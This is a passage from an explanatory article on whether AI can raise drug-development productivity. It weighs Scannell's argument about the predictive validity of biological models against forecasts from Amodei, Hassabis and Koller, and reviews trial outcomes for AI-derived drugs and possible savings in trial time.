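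Career incentives also discourage work on better disease models. Scientists who admit that their disease model is bad may see their programme cut. Academics gain little from spending years checking whether a mouse responds to known drugs as people do, and an exciting false positive can do more for a career than a dull true negative. Scannell calls that last point the most cynical version of the case, and he says some drug companies take model quality very seriously.

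Standard valuation methods hide the problem from investors. They assign each phase a probability of success and treat the phases as independent, although the whole purpose of Phase II is to predict Phase III. In work with John Mellnik in 2025, Scannell broke that probability into parts:

Chance of passing = (share of good drugs × true positive rate) + (share of bad drugs × false positive rate)

Suppose 30 of 100 drugs entering Phase II are good. One trial design passes 24 good drugs and 6 bad ones, while another passes 15 of each. Both have a 30% success rate, so the usual method values them equally, even though 80% of the drugs that pass the first trial are good, compared with 50% for the second. The expanded formula lets a company estimate how much the better trial is worth. Scannell has used the method with Emulate, which makes chips that imitate human organs, to estimate the financial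 value of better tests for liver toxicity.

### Who gains when discovery gets cheaper

Scannell is surprised that discussions of AI so rarely consider who would keep the money. If AI makes one step cheap while others stay slow, the companies that control the slow steps can charge more, and the system as a whole may gain little. He says that he and economists studying markets for research found, in a theoretical model, that under some assumptions the value of a new technology tends to go to large companies further along the chain. He does not claim to know where the gains from AI will go.

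Prices are consistent with this view. According to a16z's *Uneven Frontiers*, drug companies often pay tens of millions of dollars up front for a candidate that has not reached human trials, and hundreds of millions to billions for one with strong Phase II results. Much of that gap reflects risk. In the example above, a candidate entering Phase I has about a 10% chance of approval, compared with 54% for one that has passed Phase II. The prices show how much buyers value human evidence, but not that the owners of the bottleneck are taking an unusual share.

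Bruce Booth, an early-stage biotech investor, made a related argument in October 2026. Pearlman (2026) reports in *The Power of the Gatekeeper* that Booth, a self-described believer in AI for biology, expects a "drug abundance" that will worsen the industry's overall productivity problem. Pearlman compares the result to seven lanes of traffic feeding one slow toll booth, where a Ferrari gets through no sooner than an old Toyota.

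Booth's prediction is gloomier than Scannell's, and it does not follow from the simple arithmetic, because twice as many equally good candidates would leave productivity unchanged. Productivity would fall if the extra candidates were worse, or if they crowded around the same targets. Scannell thinks crowding may already have happened in cancer, where high US prices drew in so much money that many companies are pursuing a limited set of targets. He suspects failure rates rose as a result, though he has not seen a proper analysis. He expects AI to set off similar gold rushes if it works as well as people hope.

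### The factory comparison

Scannell borrows a distinction from the innovation scholar Fred Steward. A "technoscientific" problem, such as landing on the Moon, can be solved with enough engineers and money. A "sociotechnical" problem requires technology, regulation, markets and working habits to change together, as they did when refrigeration spread through the food supply. Scannell considers AI in drug research mostly a sociotechnical problem.

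His example is the electrification of American factories. He takes it from Shaywitz, who credits the historical research to Paul David of Stanford. Steam-powered factories had one large engine that drove belts and shafts, and the layout of the shafts determined where people worked. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a single large electric motor and changed nothing else, so productivity barely rose. The large gains came over the next 20 or 30 years, as owners rebuilt their factories around power delivered to each workstation. Scannell suspects that many biotech companies that call themselves "AI-native" have only added AI to the old way of working, and that nobody yet knows what a company rebuilt around AI will look like.

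Shaywitz's experience at Merck suggests why reorganisation is slow. Biomarkers, which are measurable signs of disease or of a drug's effect, were expected to show sooner whether a drug was working. But teams wanted extensive validation of a biomarker before they would stop or redirect a project because of it, and regulators required much more before they would accept it as the main measure in a trial.

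The comparison with electricity supports Scannell's caution about the near term, but it gives less support to the view that AI will never matter much, because electricity did eventually transform factories. It also doesn't show how long the delay will be this time. AI might spread faster than electric motors did, since a company can adopt software without rebuilding its premises, but patients in a trial will still need months or years of treatment and follow-up.

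### Where Scannell expects AI to help

Scannell told Lubroth that "the best thing is quality plus quantity", and that he is enthusiastic about companies that first build a test that captures the right biology and then use AI to run it at scale or extract more from the results. The 2026 Perspective similarly recommends that researchers start from the decision they need to improve, establish that a laboratory measurement predicts the clinical outcome, and only then generate data in bulk. It also recommends that they correct their biological models as trial results come in. According to the article, some of the necessary datasets may be more than any one organisation has the means or incentive to produce, and Shaywitz sees a role for public funders and disease charities.

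Scannell praises several companies. He guesses that Noetik starts from human data, and he thinks Axiom is doing good work on predicting toxicity. He also says Orakl Oncology, Valid Therapeutics and Biotx.ai take biology extremely seriously, but he discloses that he advises all three, so his endorsement of them is not independent. He offers no trial results for any of the five.

Scannell's own company, Etheros, depends on animal evidence in neurodegeneration, a field where he distrusts most models. He defends this evidence by arguing that the company's animal studies show "uncorrelated wrongness": they covered conditions ranging from spinal damage to normal ageing, so each model should be wrong in a different way, and a benefit that appears in all of them is less likely to be an error. This fits his mathematics, in which an extra test helps only if it adds new information. But all the studies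 came from the research programme of the scientist who created the compounds, and any weakness the animals share, such as a difference from humans in how the disease develops, would affect every result.

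## Whether AI can raise the odds that a drug works in patients

Scannell's argument would be much weaker if AI could make biological models more predictive as well as speed up the search for molecules. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicts that it will. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and used to work in biology. He thinks the objection "garbage in, garbage out" wrongly assumes that AI can only analyse the data people give it. He expects a future AI system to be a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs robots or people to carry them out, and invents new ways of measuring living systems.

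### Inventing better biological models

Amodei's forecast depends on his estimate that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. These discoveries are often tools for measuring or altering cells, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene editor. Amodei guesses that sufficiently powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and so fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years.

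He also suggests that AI could develop cell and animal models that better predict results in humans, which Scannell considers the most valuable improvement. The hepatitis C replicon is a good example of what such models could achieve, and more or better researchers might have found it earlier.

AI could speed up the invention of biological models much more than their validation. An AI system might propose a hundred new cell cultures for Alzheimer's disease, but researchers have few effective Alzheimer's drugs to check them against, so much of the validation would have to wait for new trials.

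Amodei's recent public predictions are bolder than those in the essay. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he predicted AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (TechSpot, 2026) quotes him telling investors in a November video that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. The video promoted Anthropic's stock market flotation, so he had a strong financial reason to be optimistic. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, and other doctors called the timeline impossible.

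Their objection rests partly on how long trials take. A new drug typically spends seven years in human testing, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. At that pace, a cure would have to enter trials within about three years to arrive within ten. Amodei assumes in his essay that a very effective drug could get through the whole process in about a year.

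Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, has made a similar forecast. He told the CBS programme 60 Minutes in April 2025 that AI might help to end disease "within the next decade or so". Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new funding in November 2026 and quoted him as saying that its system was designing molecules with "unprecedented precision and speed". He also said that the money would pay for AI models of biology and a deeper understanding of disease, which suggests that he, too, sees better molecules as only part of the solution. The company reports positive preclinical results but has not yet started a human trial.

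AI shows early signs of doing the kind of work Amodei describes. Mion reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered a molecular machine that may be a new gene-editing mechanism. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes the company's partnerships with six organisations and its own drug programmes, including some for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. These are sensible places to start, but Scannell already expects progress in diseases with a simple genetic cause, so success there would be weaker evidence that AI can help with Alzheimer's or depression.

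Anthropic has also built a laboratory for physical experiments. Its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, told Reuters that real lab work is "still and will be for a while" the final test in biology, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026). He and Scannell agree that biology needs experiments, but they differ over how much AI can speed up what researchers learn from them.

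### Predicting how cells respond

A more limited proposal is to replace some experiments with "virtual cells". Karim and Maini (2026), in *The Virtual Cell Revolution*, define these as computational models, trained on human biological data, that simulate how a cell responds to a drug or a genetic change. They hope virtual cells will make testing faster, cheaper and more accurate.

Early virtual cells did badly against very simple methods. In August 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders published a comparison in Nature Methods using data from an experiment in which researchers had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. They trained seven deep-learning models on all the single-gene results and half the pairs, then compared the models' predictions for the other pairs with the measured results. None beat a baseline that added the separate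 effects of the two genes.

The models did no better at predicting the effects of gene changes that were not in their training data. None consistently beat a simple linear model or the average of the training results. Training on data from large collections of undisturbed cells helped only a little, while training on data from other experiments that altered genes helped more, so the models' weakness may have come partly from their training data.

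Newer models are trained on much more of the useful kind of data. According to *Sources & Evidence*, the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, trained its State model on more than 100 million cells that researchers had altered with drugs or genetic changes. Arc reported that State outperformed simple baselines on large datasets. The biotech company Xaira trained its X-Cell model on 25.6 million altered cells from 16 biological contexts, and reported that it could make predictions for human immune cells that were not in its training data. Both results suggest that later models can overcome the failure of the early ones.

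Even a perfect virtual cell would have the same weaknesses as the cell experiment it imitates. Virtual cells could still raise predictive validity if they let researchers study cells that are more relevant to a disease but too scarce or difficult to use in large experiments. In *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, Greka (2026) argues that predicting how human cells respond to disease-causing changes is the key to finding better targets. Greka hopes to find "nodes", mechanisms that several diseases share and that drugs can act on. If such nodes are common, researchers could make progress without mapping every disease separately.

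### Biology that nobody has measured

Koller, who founded the drug company insitro, doubts that today's data are nearly sufficient. Her 2026 essay *Drug Discovery Has No Magic Wands* divides drug research into finding the mechanism behind a disease, making a drug that acts on it, and matching the drug to patients. AI has made its most visible progress on making drugs. insitro's *Introducing Deep Phenotype* repeats the metaphor that researchers are making "better keys" for the "wrong locks", meaning better drugs that act on the wrong mechanisms.

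Koller estimates in companion notes how much biology remains unmeasured. Humans have about 19,400 protein-coding genes and several hundred cell types, so switching off each gene in each cell type would take roughly ten million experiments. Researchers have tested about 10,000 such changes in fewer than a hundred contexts, nearly all of them cell lines. Testing genes in pairs would raise the number of experiments needed to at least ten billion, before counting different doses, times or stages of disease.

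This gap is easy to miss when comparing amounts of data. Collections of single-cell data take up 10 to 50 terabytes, compared with only one or two for the database of protein structures predicted by AlphaFold. But proteins fold in similar ways across species, whereas many human diseases have no close animal equivalent. The two most widely used mouse models of Alzheimer's reproduce only about 30% of the protein changes found in people with the disease, or about 42% when researchers add further features of the disease to the mice.

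Hudson (2026) quotes a broader estimate from Dave Ricks, chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, who thinks researchers may know 10% to 15% of human biology. Nobody can measure such a percentage, so it is best read as an experienced executive's impression. Koller's count is more concrete, but it probably overstates how much AI needs, because AI models are meant to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run. Koller accepts that companies can make medicines without a complete model of human biology. Shaywitz adds that a reliable pattern can be useful even if nobody understands the mechanism behind it.

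Her other objection, about feedback, is harder to answer. A programmer can run code and see at once whether it works, so AI systems can practise on millions of examples. The equivalent test of a drug is a human trial, which costs millions and takes years, and more computing power cannot make a slow disease progress faster.

Koller expects AI to transform health eventually, and she proposes measuring more human biology and building AI models for particular diseases. This is also insitro's business, so she has a commercial interest in the argument. Still, AstraZeneca's experience suggests that better choices can raise success rates within a few years. After the company adopted the "Five Rs", the share of its candidates that completed Phase III successfully rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. The company said the main remaining cause of failure was a wrong hypothesis about the disease.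 The figures come from a before-and-after comparison at one company, so other changes may explain some of the improvement.

### Toxicity and the choice of patients

AI already helps with toxicity. Szalay reports that AI models of toxicity and drug metabolism have improved greatly, thanks partly to large public datasets, and that most drug companies use them. In *Evolving Drug Discovery*, Kazimi (2026), chief executive of the biotech company Nimbus, describes a project in which a compound risked interfering with a channel that controls heart rhythm. Kazimi says researchers built a model of the relevant chemistry in nine days and used it to fix the problem.

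Better toxicity prediction could prevent only a minority of late failures. Koller's notes cite a study that followed 640 drugs in the large trials that companies use to seek approval. About 54% failed, 17% of those for safety and 57% for lack of efficacy. If every safety failure had succeeded, the success rate would have risen from 46% to about 55%, compared with about 77% if every efficacy failure had succeeded. These figures do not count the money toxicity models save by removing dangerous compounds before they reach trials.

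AI might also improve efficacy by identifying the patients most likely to respond. A drug that works in a fifth of patients can look useless in a trial that enrols everyone. But Szalay explains that such predictions are hard to learn from past patients. When a cancer patient returns after treatment, the tumour has usually changed, so researchers cannot see how the original tumour would have responded to a different drug. Some companies have tried to avoid this problem by training AI on data from completed trials of older drugs to find groups of patients who benefited. In 2023, Szalay wrote that these efforts had not been "wildly successful".

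### How AI-derived drugs have done in trials

In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues published the first systematic count of AI-derived drugs in Drug Discovery Today. Of the 24 drugs that had completed Phase I, 21 had succeeded, well above the industry average. Of the ten that had completed Phase II, four had succeeded, which is about average.

This pattern fits Scannell's argument, since efficacy matters little until Phase II. But ten drugs are far too few to test it well, because four successes in ten are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. If the normal rate were 30%, it would take about 80 completed Phase II programmes to reliably detect a rise to 45%.

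Even if nothing else changed, higher Phase I success would raise the number of approvals in the earlier example of 100 candidates from 9.7 to 14.2. The gain per dollar would be smaller, because 46% more drugs would go on to the expensive later phases.

The evidence had changed little by July 2026. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reported that few AI drugs had reached trials and that their Phase I advantage might not last in later testing.

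The label "AI-discovered" also covers very different kinds of work, as four of the best-known drugs show.

| Drug and disease | What the computer methods contributed | Was the target already proven in patients? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, psoriasis | Design of the molecule | Yes | Succeeded in Phase III |
| Rentosertib, lung fibrosis | Choice of target and design of the molecule | No | Promising small Phase IIa trial |
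| REC-994, blood vessel malformations in the brain | Choice of an existing compound from images of cells | No | Dropped after Phase II |
| VRG50635, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) | Choice of target from patient tissue | No | Failed in an early trial |

Zasocitinib is the most advanced. Nimbus developed it with the software company Schrödinger, using physics simulations as well as machine learning, and sold it to the Japanese company Takeda for $4 billion up front. In December 2025 Takeda announced that the drug had beaten placebo in two Phase III trials and that it planned to apply for approval. Zasocitinib blocks a protein called TYK2, which was already known to be a good target in patients because regulators had approved another drug that blocks it. Its success therefore doesn't test Scannell's claim, though it does show that computers can help design an excellent molecule.

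Rentosertib is a much better test. Insilico Medicine used AI both to select the protein TNIK as a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design a molecule that blocks it. The Phase IIa trial, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but researchers also measured how much air patients could forcefully breathe out, which normally declines as the disease progresses.

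At the highest daily dose, this volume rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres, while on placebo it fell by 20.3 millilitres. Insilico had first announced a placebo decline of 62.3 millilitres, which made the drug look better. Each group had only 17 or 18 patients, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped. The result is encouraging but needs confirmation in a larger and longer trial, since trials of earlier drugs for the disease followed patients for a year.

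One of the two failures was REC-994. Recursion, a company that uses AI to analyse images of cells, found it by looking for compounds that made diseased cells look healthier. In Phase II the drug appeared safe, and early brain scans suggested a benefit. Longer follow-up did not confirm the benefit, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025. If Scannell is right, we should expect failures like this, in which AI analyses a biological model well but results in the model don't predict what happens in patients.

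Verge Genomics chose its ALS target using data from patients' own tissue, so a reliance on mice cannot fully explain the failure. Tissue from people who have died of a disease may show the disease's effects on cells but not its cause. Human data can therefore have low predictive validity too.

More evidence of this kind may come slowly if companies use AI mainly on familiar targets. Koller's notes cite an analysis by the consultancy L.E.K. in which 37 targets accounted for about a quarter of all drug–target pairs in development in 2024. The number of new targets entering development fell from about 100 a year before the pandemic to 30 in 2024, although the total number of programmes had nearly doubled since 2015.

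### Faster and cheaper trials

AI could also raise productivity without improving the odds of success, by making trials cheaper so that the same budget pays for more of them. Trials account for about 68% of out-of-pocket development costs, so cutting their cost by a fifth would yield about 16% more drugs per dollar. Scannell's argument about biological models gives no reason to doubt this gain, but the gain would reverse only about two years of the decline that Eroom's law describes.

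Saving time is also valuable. If a company needs a 10% annual return, income that arrives 15 months sooner is worth about 13% more. An earlier launch can give the company longer to sell the drug before its patent expires, and patients get the treatment sooner.

Koller's notes estimate how much time AI could save between choosing a candidate and launching the drug.

| Part of the timeline | Months | Months AI could save |
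|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work required before human trials | 12 | 1.2–3.0 |
| Running trials, including much of the recruitment | 26 | 10.4–15.6 |
| Treating and following patients | 54 | 0 |
| Regulatory review | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 108 | 11.6–18.6 |

The saving comes to between 11% and 17%. Most of it would come from finding patients, choosing hospitals and handling data. Recruitment has plenty of room to improve, since the average time it took in Phase III trials rose from about 13 months in 2008–2011 to 18 months in 2016–2019. Companies that sell AI tools often promise to shorten trials by 30% to 50%, but according to Koller's notes, those figures mostly describe the administrative work.

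These figures are assumed, not measured, and the assumption that AI would save no time in regulatory review may be too pessimistic. If regulators used AI to halve their review time, the largest saving would rise to about 25%. Faster drug discovery would add to this saving, although Kazimi notes that discovery usually takes only about the first four years of a process that lasts a decade or more.

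Companies are already using AI for some of this work. Udinmwen (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*, reports that a large drug company uses Claude to predict whether expensive trials will succeed. According to Newsroom America, Pfizer's chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, says the company uses AI "for everything", including summarising thousands of safety reports. Pfizer wants to double the number of promising drugs it can successfully test in late-stage trials, and Boshoff says AI is helping gradually. The time savings are not yet visible across the industry, where average development times grew in 2025.

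Amodei expects faster trials for a different reason. He argues that many are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect a benefit. This is statistically sound, since a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients. He also points to the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators authorised within about nine months.

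The vaccine trials were quick partly because they took place during a pandemic, when enough unvaccinated volunteers caught the virus within months to show that the vaccines worked. A trial of a treatment to prevent Alzheimer's might take years even if the treatment worked perfectly, because most people in the placebo group would not become ill for a long time. An early measurement that reliably predicted later illness could shorten the wait, as the sweat test did in cystic fibrosis. But to show that the measurement was reliable, researchers would first have to follow some patients until the illness appeared.
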